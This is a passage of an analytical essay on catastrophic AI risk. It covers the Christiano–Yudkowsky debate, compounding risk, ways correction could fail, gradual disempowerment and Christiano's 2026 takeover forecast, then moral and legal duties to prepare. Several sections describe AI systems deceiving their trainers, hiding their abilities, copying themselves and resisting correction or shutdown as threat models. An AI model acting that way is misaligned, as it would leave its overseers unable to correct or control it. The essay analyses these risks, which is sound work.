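He agreed with much of the argument. He thought powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, that there might be no clear warning beforehand, and that the world could go from feeling AI's effects to being unrecognisable within years or even months.

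Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. His main objection was that Yudkowsky often blurred this claim with another, which Christiano rejected, that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before that try.

When Christiaan Barnard performed the first human heart transplant in 1967, he had one chance with that patient, but he had practised on dogs. Practice had taught him a lot, and the new heart worked. But it wasn't enough to save the patient, who died of pneumonia eighteen days later, after drugs meant to stop his body rejecting the heart had weakened his defences.

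Christiano gave several reasons why practice should help with AI. Researchers can deliberately create small examples of a failure, including AI that deceives its trainers. Christiano also thought that even if deception hides half the problems from researchers' tests, this barely changes the overall chance of success. If they never solve deception, they have already lost and the hidden problems hardly matter, but solving it would let them trust their tests again and study whatever comes next.

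He also doubted that an AI could hide its abilities for long. Training rewards impressive work, so it should weed out systems that hold back. That means people should see an AI do something slightly less impressive before they have one that can invent a catastrophic technology. Developers also don't have to jump from a weak system to a strong one, because they can keep training a system as it gradually improves.

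Finally, he expected AI itself to help, because systems that can double the pace of AI research should also greatly speed up alignment research. Humans would still have to judge the results, but checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one.

Christiano did think AI developers would lack one kind of feedback, pressure from the market. Most products have to work before anyone will buy them, so their makers have to fix the faults. But he expected companies to be able to sell valuable AI without having solved alignment, so the market would not force them to solve it until too late. The market did not correct leaded petrol either, because the fuel ran engines well and drivers had no reason to complain. Christiano thought the lack of market pressure made the problem vastly harder for institutions, which have to act without being prompted by failing products, but not much harder for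 scientists.

His reply defeats the claim that people cannot learn beforehand. It is less clear that Yudkowsky had made that claim, given what he wrote about weaker systems, and readers argued about this again under his later essay *Irretrievability*. But the reply doesn't settle how much of what people learn from weaker systems will apply to more powerful ones. Even if AI improves in small steps, one of those steps leads from a system that could not take over to one that could, and small steps are safer only if warning signs appear before a catastrophe.

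In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky answered with the example of the Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France began building in 1929. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost everything.) The French had studied the previous war and made many separate preparations, but these turned out to be parts of a single attempt, which failed when the Germans came through the Ardennes forest in 1940 and France fell.

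That is a good answer to anyone who thinks many small tries make the large one repeatable. But Yudkowsky also mentions that French war games had suggested the Germans might get through the Ardennes, and that the French ignored the games. If so, France failed to act on a lesson it already had, which is closer to the problem Christiano described.

### How small risks add up

A developer might accept all this and reply that each new system carries only a small risk. Suppose that developers take ten steps towards more powerful AI and each has a 2% chance of ruin, meaning a disaster that nobody can undo. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting through all ten is

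0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

If each of ten steps carries a 2% chance of ruin, the chance of ruin over all ten is 18%, whether one company takes them all or ten companies take one each. After 35 such steps, the chance of having survived is slightly below half. A company that loses a prototype in 2% of its tests can build another, but ruin rules out any later tests.

"Independent" means that surviving one step says nothing about the next, and this may not be true of AI. Other assumptions give very different results:

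| Assumption about the ten steps | Chance of getting through |
|---|---|
| Every step has an independent 2% risk | 82% |
| The risk starts at 2% and halves each time, because people learn | 96% |
| There is a 2% chance of one hidden flaw, which would cause ruin at the first step | 98% |
| The risk starts at 2% and rises by one percentage point each time, because the systems get stronger | 51% |

Christiano's 2022 reply gives reasons to expect something like the second row, and Yudkowsky's arguments point to the fourth, with much higher numbers. Both patterns can start with the same small risk. So a developer who wants to defend a series of steps has to show how the risk changes from one step to the next, not only that the next step's risk is low.

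### How the window for response could close

Extinction is the simplest case, since nobody would be left to respond. It also requires the most, because an AI would have to be able to kill everyone. People could lose the chance to correct a mistake in several other ways while still alive.

An AI system could resist correction. A system that pursues a goal usually has a reason to stop people from changing that goal, because a changed system would no longer pursue it. If the system can copy itself to other computers or mislead the people checking it, those people might know what is wrong and still be unable to fix it. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the ability to resist correction as a separate threshold, which an AI might cross before it could kill anyone.

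The means of correction can also break when the system does not resist. Yudkowsky's example in *Irretrievability* is the Viking 1 lander, which had worked on Mars for six years when engineers sent it a software update in November 1982 to help its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could never receive another update. Remote repair often works. In 2024 NASA engineers restored Voyager 1 from more than 24 billion kilometres away by moving its code off a failed memory chip. But any repair made through the system itself can damage the channel needed for the next one.

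Dependence on an AI system could keep people from correcting a mistake even if the off switch works. Countries don't shut down their power stations to end electrocutions, because hospitals and water pumps would stop. If banks, hospitals and power grids come to rely on an AI system and nobody remembers how to run them without it, switching it off could be worse than most of the harms it causes. People can largely prevent this by keeping alternatives in working order, though each company saves money by dropping its own.

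Developers can also lose control of a system by releasing it. A model's weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its neural network. Anyone who has them can run the system on their own computers and try to train its safeguards away. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly online. Inspectors could trace the poisonous elixir of 1937 because each gallon was in one place, but nobody can trace every copy of a file.

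Bostrom had seen a similar problem in biology. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive for mice accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones, and the details soon appeared in the open literature. Releasing model weights, like releasing a virus, is permanent, but the harm may not be large. Most released models cannot cause a catastrophe, and the more a model can do, the more it matters that nobody can recall it.

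Finally, change could be so fast that the time a response needs (*R*) exceeds the window (*W*). If AI systems take over much of AI research, *W* could shrink to months while a new law still takes years. But institutions can act quickly when they already have the power to do so. The FAA used its existing powers to ground the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, whereas the bill to strengthen the FDA spent five years in Congress. Governments can therefore shorten *R* considerably by creating the necessary powers in advance.

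### Losing control without an accident

In all these cases, something goes wrong at a particular moment, even if people miss it. In January 2025, Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose control without any such moment, and without any AI system plotting to take control.

The argument starts from why economies and governments serve people at all. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. Voting and law help keep institutions serving people, and so does the fact that institutions can't function without people. If AI does the work more cheaply, that second protection weakens.

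Each decision to hand work to AI could be sensible on its own. A firm that replaces its accountants with AI saves money, and a firm that refuses may lose its customers. A ministry that lets AI draft its rules gets them sooner. But when people lose influence in one area, it becomes harder to keep in others, because people with less economic power have less influence over politics, and political decisions determine who gets the money. By the time most people object, they may no longer be able to influence these decisions.

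In 2002, Bostrom called one kind of existential disaster a "whimper", in which civilisation changes gradually but irrevocably until the things people value have nearly disappeared. Kulveit, Duvenaud and colleagues described a way this could happen with AI.

A slow loss is in some ways easier to deal with than a sudden one. People would notice lost jobs and unresponsive governments long before the loss was complete, and they could vote for taxes on AI profits or keep certain decisions for humans. Learning from harm could work here if people act while they still have influence.

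The argument depends heavily on the premise that institutions stop serving people they don't need. Oil states offer a rough test of this, since their rulers depend less on taxing their citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that growing oil income did not generally make them more authoritarian. Even the richest oil state needs people to run it, so neither finding is much evidence about an economy that doesn't need people.

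### Christiano's forecast in November 2026

On 9 November 2026 Christiano opened the AI Safety Foundation's *AI alignment* (2026), the first of three Hinton Lectures in Toronto, by saying he thought there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He called this his most important sentence.

He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one who tried to stop the US military. He put the chance of this at "something like a coin flip" if development goes as fast as possible, according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), but hoped it was lower because governments might slow development. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosted the lectures, told the same audience that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it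 under control, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026).

A week later, Christiano gave shorter-term figures in an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He thought the risk of takeover over the next year was nearer to 10% than to 1%, and "significantly more" than 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three unless developers slowed down.

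The 10% and 50% estimates are consistent. A 50% risk over three years is about 21% a year if the yearly risk is constant (0.79³ ≈ 0.5), but that assumes development at full speed, while the 10% allows for the possibility that developers slow down. Both estimates are one expert's judgement, and he said himself that it was hard to say what counted as a high risk. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, adds that Christiano, who had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, was speaking as a private citizen.

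With this forecast, Christiano conceded that time is short. This weakens his earlier reply to Yudkowsky, which relied on people having the chance to study weaker systems and fix what they found. He also told Patel that companies' risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough for them to notice when things start to go wrong. These views do not necessarily mean that he has come round to Yudkowsky's side.

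But Christiano had already said in 2022 that a takeover was a real possibility, and he still thinks people can learn before it. According to Patel's summary, he expects that better grading of AI systems, and fixes for the ways they cheat to get high scores, will help for the next few generations of models. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and hopes that AI systems will work out the rest. He called it "reasonably likely" that many people would die, but did not predict that everyone would. Wells's subheading, that AI will probably kill most of us, overstates this. Christiano did say that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, but the most likely of many causes can still have a probability well below half.

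Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. Otherwise, if a company slowed down for safety, a rival might steal its work and carry on. Constantin reports his estimate that better security would take at least some months, possibly six to twelve. If superintelligence could arrive within twelve months, a company that waits for a clearer sign before starting on security may be too late. Christiano admitted that few people share his view about pausing.

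In November 2025, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger similarly judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but said he was still very worried about later ones (evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*).

### What follows and what needs evidence

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Most of the versions above are valid, or nearly so, when their conclusions are modest. But each relies on at least one premise that only evidence about AI and people can support.

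| Argument | What follows | What needs evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction leaves nobody to learn | People have to prevent it | Whether AI could cause it |
| There will be no agreed alarm | Waiting for agreement may mean waiting too long | Whether the signs really will stay in dispute |
| The first critical try | Safeguards must work before anyone has tested them in the conditions that matter | How far lessons from weaker systems carry over |
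| Nobody can recall released weights | A dangerous ability stays available | What the released system can do, and whether defences can keep up |
| Gradual disempowerment | People may lose the power to object before they use it | Whether institutions stop serving people they don't need |

The premise about what carries over probably matters most, because it largely determines whether the risk falls or rises with each step. Researchers can partly test it by checking whether a safety method developed on one generation of AI still works on the next. Repeated successes would support Christiano's view, but they could never include the step where a failure would leave no second attempt.

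Having only one critical try does not by itself make earlier lessons worthless, as Christiano showed, or mean that developers should stop, though both inferences are common. Skydivers can't retry a failed jump either, so they check the parachute and pack a reserve. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that nobody yet knows how to make the equivalent of a parachute for AI. If they are right, the case for stopping is very strong.

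## Whether anyone is obliged to prepare, 1979 to 2026

The risk of a terrible, irreversible catastrophe does not by itself oblige any particular person to act. There must also be a reason why some people owe that effort to others. Since 1979, philosophers, economists and lawyers have looked for that reason in the growth of human power, the interests of people not yet born, the safety of people alive now, and the wrong of putting others in danger. The case is strongest when it concerns people alive now, because it then holds regardless of how much future people count. That case is enough to establish a duty to prepare, but a duty to stop developing AI requires further premises about what stopping would achieve.

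### Responsibility that grows with power

In *Technology and Responsibility*, the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas (1972) argued that for most of history nobody could do lasting damage to the world. Farmers ploughed the same ground every year and the earth recovered, so moral rules such as loving one's neighbour dealt with people who were alive and close by. Modern technology had changed this, Jonas argued. Its effects now cross the planet, build up over generations and are often irreversible, so he thought people's responsibility had to extend as far as their power.

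Jonas thought that people who use a powerful technology have a duty to find out what it will do. He expected them to fall short, because people learn to build things faster than they learn to predict the effects. He saw that ignorance as a reason for restraint rather than an excuse. He also thought the duty fell more on governments than on private individuals, and that governments would tend to neglect it because "the unborn are powerless" and only living people can complain to them.

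In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, Jonas added that when forecasts conflict, people should give "the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss" (quoted in Dinneen, *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, 2014).

People can act on this rule without believing that disaster will come, just as they fit smoke alarms without expecting a fire. Jonas pointed out that people predict disasters to prevent them. In a passage that appears in Claremont Review of Books' *technology philosophy and faith*, he called it "the height of injustice" to mock alarmists later because things turned out well. That is fair to the chemists who warned about the ozone layer, but someone whose warning was wrong from the start can claim the same credit.

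Jonas tied the rule to a narrow principle, that nobody may gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. Without that limit the rule would be unworkable, because people can attach a forecast of doom to almost any choice. Suppose one expert predicts that AI will cure most cancers and another that it will kill everyone. Losing the cures would be a grave loss, but humanity would survive it, so the rule favours caution. The rule gives no answer if AI might also be the only way to stop an engineered plague, because humanity is then at stake whatever people choose.

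Jonas mostly left probabilities out of that choice, though they could help with it. Guillaume (2019) explains in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* that, for Jonas, the mere possibility of such a disaster is enough to create an absolute duty to avoid it. This is much stricter than the precautionary principle, whose defenders expect to adjust their measures as they learn more. The physicists who checked in 1942 whether a bomb could ignite the air could not have fully satisfied Jonas, because they could not rule out their own mistakes.

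Jonas also had trouble explaining why humanity must continue at all. He admitted that a person can choose present happiness over future people's existence without contradicting themselves. He argued that living things have purposes, that having purposes is good in itself, and that beings capable of responsibility must therefore make sure that such beings go on existing. Guillaume thinks Jonas never properly established the metaphysics this argument needs. Jonas himself discussed where moral rules could come from in a 1972 text and wrote, "here is where I get stuck".

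He was pessimistic about politics too. In the book he considered whether only a well-meaning tyranny could impose the necessary sacrifices, perhaps by deceiving the public. Dinneen reads these passages as warnings, meant to frighten people into changing while they still had a choice, but a duty that only a tyranny could carry out would still be of little use to a democracy.

The connection between power and responsibility does not depend on any claim about the purposes of living things. A lorry driver has to take more care than a cyclist because a lorry can kill more people. Similarly, a company training the most capable AI systems has to take more care than a student with a small model.

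### People who do not exist yet

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the surviving 1% could eventually rebuild, and humanity might then last for an extremely long time.

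*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) found, as Parfit had expected, that most people did not think extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that humanity could recover from, though they wanted to prevent it. In one survey of the British and American public, only 23% judged it uniquely bad. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future lives would be much better than today's. Surveys can't show who is right, but these suggest that many people reject Parfit's conclusion only because they haven't thought about the future.

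Philosophers who think that improving the far future is a leading moral priority are called longtermists. Some of them have put numbers on Parfit's comparison. In 2013 Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any time for the next billion years. If each lives for a century, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save

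10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives on average,

which is a hundred million. In 2021 Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimated that early work on detecting dangerous asteroids had cost 14 cents for each life it could expect to save. Anti-malaria bed nets save a life for about $5,000, according to the charity evaluator GiveWell. If the longtermists' sums are right, almost any other use of money looks like a mistake.

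Some philosophers reject the calculations because they see no duty to create happy people, only a duty to treat people well once they exist. On this view, extinction is terrible for those who die, but nobody loses anything by never being born. People who hold this view can still care about later generations if a catastrophe leaves survivors, because those generations will have to live with the damage.

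In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count fully, but disputes the arithmetic. He points out that Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point is a change in the chance that humanity lasts the whole billion years. For humanity to have even that much chance (10⁻⁸) of lasting that long, the risk of extinction would have to stay below about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. People alive now might lower that figure, but they have very little control over the risk in the next ten million centuries.

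In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad used a simple model to show that cutting this century's extinction risk by a fraction *f* is worth *f* centuries of human life, however high the risk is. The model assumes that every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction. If that risk is 20%, humanity can expect to last about five centuries, counting this one, provided it survives this one. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, which adds half a century of human life on average. If the risk is 2%, survival is worth about fifty centuries, but halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by only one percentage point, which again adds half a century.

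| Risk of extinction per century | Centuries humanity can expect if it survives this one | Value of halving this century's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% forever | 5 | half a century |
| 2% forever | 50 | half a century |
| 20% now, 0.1% afterwards | 1,000 | 100 centuries |

The last row shows that longtermists can recover their huge numbers only by assuming that the present is unusually dangerous and that later centuries will be very safe. Thorstad thinks the evidence for this is poor. A reply to him, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, argues that long-run risk may be far lower than he assumes, and quotes the longtermist Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. It is plausible that a well-controlled superintelligence would protect people from every later danger, but also that each century will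 bring a new technology as dangerous as AI. Nobody has good evidence about the year 3000, so the largest numbers are mostly guesses.

The guess also affects whether a donor should give to prevent extinction or to help people now. Thorstad reworked a well-known estimate of the value of spending $250 billion to prevent engineered pandemics. In one version of the original estimate, an extra year of human life cost $18 to $50, counting future people, compared with about $100 through the best global health charities. When Thorstad added a 20% chance per century that humanity would die out anyway, mostly from other causes, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000, but a 1% chance hardly changed it.

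But reducing extinction risk is still worth a lot after Thorstad's correction. Even in his simple model, cutting this century's risk by one hundredth is worth a hundredth of a century of human life, which is eight billion years of life for eight billion people. His correction is therefore a good answer to the claim that preventing extinction outweighs everything else, but not to the claim that people should work on it.

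### Very small chances of very large outcomes

A related worry is about small probabilities. If people simply multiply the probability of success by the number of lives at stake, a one in 10¹⁵ chance of saving 10¹⁶ lives counts as saving ten. Someone who could rescue nine drowning children for certain would then have to leave them and take the gamble. Philosophers call this "fanaticism", and many think a theory that implies it must contain a mistake.

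One remedy is to ignore chances below some threshold, but people disagree widely about where to set it. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000, because healthy men of 56 don't worry about dying within a day, and their chance of doing so was roughly that. In 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton suggested about one in two quadrillion for himself.

Buffon's threshold is far too high. At recent American death rates, a ten-mile drive has roughly a one in ten million chance of killing someone, so under his rule drivers would never bother with a seat belt. Belts make sense because people take many trips, and the small chances add up to thousands of lives a year. A one in a million chance of preventing an AI catastrophe could justify acting in the same way if it is one researcher's share of a large effort that has a good chance of working. The case is weaker if the whole effort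 has only a one in a million chance, and weaker still if that number is made up.

The danger from AI is not tiny by the estimates of the people most worried about it, such as Christiano's 10% for the next year. But a duty depends on how much a particular action would change that figure. A government might change it by a tenth of a percentage point, which is above even Buffon's threshold, but most individuals could not come close.

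### People alive now

A government can justify spending on AI safety without taking a view on the far future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley ask how much the United States should spend if it applies the method it already uses for road safety and counts only benefits to its own citizens.

The method starts from what people pay to avoid small risks. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to save, on average, one of their lives. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. It is a way of adding up what people spend on bicycle helmets or demand in extra pay for dangerous work, not a price for killing anybody. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million.

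In its simplest form, the argument takes two lines. If some measure lowers the risk of death by 0.1 percentage points for each of 333 million Americans, then

333,000,000 × 0.001 = 333,000 lives on average, and

333,000 × $10 million ≈ $3.3 trillion.

Shulman and Thornley's own calculation is more cautious:

- They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. With fewer than nine billion alive, an American's chance of dying in one is at least 5/9.
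- Lowering the chance of such a catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points therefore lowers each American's risk by about 0.055 points. Among 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million each, the lowest official value, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- They assume that the whole benefit arrives after ten years. At 7% a year, the highest official discount rate, it is worth $646 billion today.

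They list measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over the decade. The package therefore passes the test, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

Most of these assumptions are cautious, but their estimate that the measures would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. They claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand worlds like this one, and say that a full defence of this claim would need more room. The package would break even at about 0.06 points, so the conclusion would hold if the estimate were moderately too high, but not if it were ten times too high. They think 0.5 points is closer to the truth. They put the total risk this decade at about 1.85%, based on Toby Ord's estimates and the assumption that the risk is the same in every decade.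 A reduction of 0.1 points would remove about a twentieth of that.

The package is also mostly for disease, with nearly all the money going to vaccines, protective equipment and systems to detect new germs, and at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance. By the same arithmetic, $10 billion spent on AI would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000. That seems a modest requirement, but nobody can measure whether a research programme has met it, and a badly chosen one might achieve nothing.

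A government has a duty to prepare for catastrophic AI risk because protecting people's lives is one of its main jobs, and because it already makes them pay for protection from smaller dangers. Good value alone would not make preparing a duty. But if a government spends people's taxes on safer roads and ignores a cheaper way to save more lives, it owes them an explanation.

People with more urgent needs could still object that the money should go to them. The package would save an average of five million lives worldwide, or one for every $80,000, or one for every $16,000 on Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate. Bed nets save a life for less than either amount. But malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, so bed nets could never use up $400 billion, and a government that cancelled its pandemic programme would probably not spend the savings on bed nets in Africa. The objection is much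 stronger for a private donor choosing between two charities.

Shulman and Thornley think longtermist reasoning would demand too much of governments. If future people count for nearly everything, a state should cut pensions, medical care and parks for a minuscule reduction in the risk of extinction, and voters would throw out any government that tried. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found something similar when they asked Americans to rank eight public issues. Reducing the risk of extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Yet in another survey, which didn't ask about other issues, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority.

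### Putting other people in danger

The duty discussed so far is a duty to help, like a passer-by's duty to help someone who is drowning. But somebody who pushed them in has a much stronger duty. If advanced AI is dangerous, its developers are creating the danger, and they need a justification for exposing other people to it.

A ban on exposing others to any danger would be absurd, since every driver puts pedestrians at risk. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that everyone has a right not to be exposed to danger by others, and that this right is overridden only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's own advantage. Driving can meet this condition. A pedestrian runs a small risk from other people's cars, but ambulances and delivery vans use the same roads, and the pedestrian may drive too. Driving would not meet the condition merely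 because drivers as a group gain more than pedestrians lose.

AI could meet Hansson's condition if its benefits spread widely. A farmer in Malawi who never uses a chatbot might still get a better vaccine because of AI. But the farmer could probably get the same vaccine a few years later from a more careful industry. To justify the extra risk of haste, developers would have to show that the haste itself benefits the farmer and not only the company that finishes first. Fairness is also doubtful while a few companies make the decisions and collect most of the profits, and people all over the world share the danger.

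Contractualists, who follow the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, also refuse to justify a danger to one person simply by adding up small benefits to others. They ask whether anyone's complaint against a policy is stronger than every complaint against the alternative. They disagree about how to measure complaints when a policy is risky.

In 2015 Johann Frick explained the disagreement with an example. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine will save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. The other will give each child a 99.9% chance of complete protection and a 0.1% chance of death. Every child has better prospects with the second vaccine if we judge the choice beforehand (*ex ante*), since most parents would accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of death to avoid certain disability. But about a thousand children will die, and if we judge the choice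 by who ends up suffering (*ex post*), each has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg would.

Both approaches have awkward results. Someone who considers only the people who end up being killed may have to forbid air travel, because a falling aircraft will eventually kill someone on the ground, and no passenger's holiday matters as much as a life. Considering only each person's prospects can mean accepting a policy that is sure to kill a thousand people, as long as nobody knows in advance who they will be.

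The two approaches mostly agree about human extinction. In Frick's case the risks are separate, so a one in a thousand chance for each child means about a thousand deaths. If a single AI disaster would kill everyone, a one in a thousand chance for each person means a 0.1% chance that everyone dies and a 99.9% chance that no one does, so each person's risk is the same as the risk that anyone dies. The dispute matters more for disasters that would kill only some people, such as an attack on one country's power grid.

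Contractualism does not always favour caution, though. Suppose faster AI research would raise a seriously ill woman's chance of survival from 10% to 20%, but add two percentage points to a healthy child's risk of death. Delay would then harm the woman's prospects more than speed would harm the child's, at least if their remaining years count equally. Contractualists don't add complaints together, so it makes no difference to them that healthy children far outnumber patients like her, though many people would see this as a reason to add the complaints together.

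Contractualists also have little basis for objecting on behalf of people who never exist, since someone who is never born cannot complain. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argued in 2017 that causing extinction would be wrong because it would harm the living, through early or painful deaths and the despair of knowing that nobody will follow them. So this approach supports a duty to prevent extinction, but not one that grows with the number of people who could live in the future.

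### Consent and compensation when everyone is exposed

A mountaineer can accept a high risk of death because she chose to climb, but people can't choose in this way when everyone on Earth shares the risk. Developers can't get consent from eight billion people, many of them infants, and anyone who refused would still be in just as much danger. Using a chatbot doesn't count as consent either, because people who never use one face the same risk.

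Requiring everyone's agreement would give each person a veto over almost everything, including measures to reduce the danger. The nearest practical substitute is a decision by an elected government after an open debate. That is a reasonable way to decide which risks a country's own citizens will bear. But American voters cannot authorise a risk to Brazilians, which is one reason to want an international agreement.

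Compensation usually makes up for part of a lack of consent. A factory that pollutes a river can pay the fishermen. But after a large enough catastrophe the company responsible couldn't pay, and after extinction there would be nobody to receive the money. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a milder version of this problem in nuclear power. Since 1957 American law has capped what the industry must pay after an accident at roughly the insurance it can obtain. The cap helps victims get money quickly, but it doesn't limit the damage. A company that can never owe more than it has will also tend to worry too little about disasters that would cost more.

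An AI company could instead pay people beforehand for bearing the risk, as employers do with dangerous jobs. The Transportation Department values a life at $11.8 million, so compensation for a 0.1% risk of death would be $11,800 per person, or about $3.9 trillion for 330 million Americans. No AI company could pay this, so none could buy the right to impose even a fairly small risk. The money would not replace consent anyway, because people could not refuse the risk as they can refuse a dangerous job.

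Prevention is therefore the main thing developers can offer the people they put at risk. The threat of paying damages does much to make companies careful about smaller harms, but when a harm would be too large for anyone to repay, developers and regulators have to take care beforehand.

### Whether international law already requires action

Druzin and colleagues base their legal case for regulating AI against the risk of extinction on the right to life as well as the precautionary principle. They note that existing rules mostly deal with narrower problems such as privacy, discrimination and consumer safety. But human rights law requires a state both to avoid killing people and to protect them from threats from others.

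States' legal duty to protect people from foreseeable threats to life is well established. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and buried nearby homes, killing 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2004 that Turkey had violated the victims' right to life by failing to act. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, wrote that states must take reasonable measures that do not impose a disproportionate burden against foreseeable threats to life from private companies.

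An AI catastrophe may not be foreseeable in this sense. Methane from rubbish had exploded before, and inspectors could measure it. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that scientists disagree about whether AI threatens human existence, and say that most experts who warn of it call the risk unclear rather than high. They rely on the precautionary principle to address this uncertainty, so much of their argument depends on the principle's legal status. In 1998 judges at the World Trade Organization declined to decide whether it was a general principle of international law. Some later courts have been more sympathetic, but lawyers still disagree.

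The law is also limited in whom it binds and protects. China has signed the treaty on civil and political rights but never ratified it. The United States has ratified it but denies that it applies outside American territory, so it would not accept any duty under the treaty to people in Brazil. Human rights courts deal mainly with living people who can show that a state has failed them, which leaves out those who might never be born.

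The duty Druzin and colleagues describe is a duty to regulate. Even if it exists, a government could probably satisfy it by requiring tests, inspections and emergency plans, and a court would be unlikely to order more while experts disagree about the danger. Their argument about what the law should recognise is serious, but no court has adopted it.

### Who would owe what

Developers have the strongest duty, since they create the danger and know the most about it. They have to test their systems, protect them from theft, tell regulators what they find, and hold a system back if they can't make the risk acceptable. They may already have a legal duty of this kind. Kierans and colleagues cite an American case from 1932 about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugboats had one, but the court held that the owner should have fitted it, because a radio cost little compared with the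 cargo lost without it. An AI company could likewise be negligent even if it is as careful as its rivals. Kierans and colleagues also point out that nuclear operators remain liable when poor security lets somebody else cause harm, and suggest treating AI companies the same way.

A developer may reply that if it held back, a less careful company would build the same system anyway. This can be a good answer to a duty to help, because nobody has a duty to make a sacrifice that achieves nothing, but it is a worse answer to a duty not to cause harm. Each member of a firing squad can truthfully say that the prisoner would die even without his bullet, but that does not make it right to shoot. A company could still argue that its presence makes everyone safer, for example because it shares its safety research. It would need evidence that this outweighs the extra pressure it puts on its rivals to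 hurry. If holding back alone is useless, the company can support rules that would bind it and its rivals.

Governments have a different role because only they can sign treaties and make every company in a country follow the same rules. Coleman and colleagues asked Americans to rate, from 1 to 7, how much various groups could do to reduce the risk of extinction. Governments scored 5.8 on average, companies 4.9 and ordinary citizens 3.0. Governments' first duty is to be able to act, which means having people who understand the technology, the power to inspect it, and a plan for what to do if an inspection finds a problem. Some critics deny that a state may restrict people's freedom because of a contested belief about danger, but this objection has little force against hiring inspectors.

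Researchers owe the knowledge and honest warnings that others cannot easily supply. Nobody can have a duty to make AI safe if nobody yet knows how, but Jonas's duty to find out still applies, because researchers can look for an answer and governments and companies can pay them to do it. Researchers don't all have to drop their other work, and a specialist in how AI systems deceive their testers has more reason to help than a specialist in medieval Latin.

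Ordinary citizens owe much less. One person's vote or letter will almost certainly change nothing, and people with sick relatives or two jobs have better uses for their time. Shulman and Thornley note that individuals also have an incentive to leave preparation to others. A fair share might be to pay a little more tax and to avoid punishing politicians who prepare for a catastrophe that doesn't happen.

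### A duty to prepare and a duty to stop

Preparing includes research, inspection, better security and new legal powers, and most of this can happen while companies continue to develop AI. Stopping development means giving up some of AI's benefits, at least for a time, including lives it would save. Shulman and Thornley's calculation does not include this loss, because their measures for AI are research and governance. It therefore does not support a pause, although people could adapt it to assess one.

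About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would prevent one in twenty of those deaths, each year of delay would mean three million more deaths. Counting only people alive now, a one-year delay would have to lower the chance of everyone's death by about 0.04 percentage points to save as many (0.000375 × 8 billion = 3 million). If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the required reduction would be about 0.4 points. People who expect very little from AI, or who think the danger is very high, will find a delay easy to justify, but people who think it would only let a less careful country catch up will not, because they would expect it to lead to more deaths without reducing the risk.

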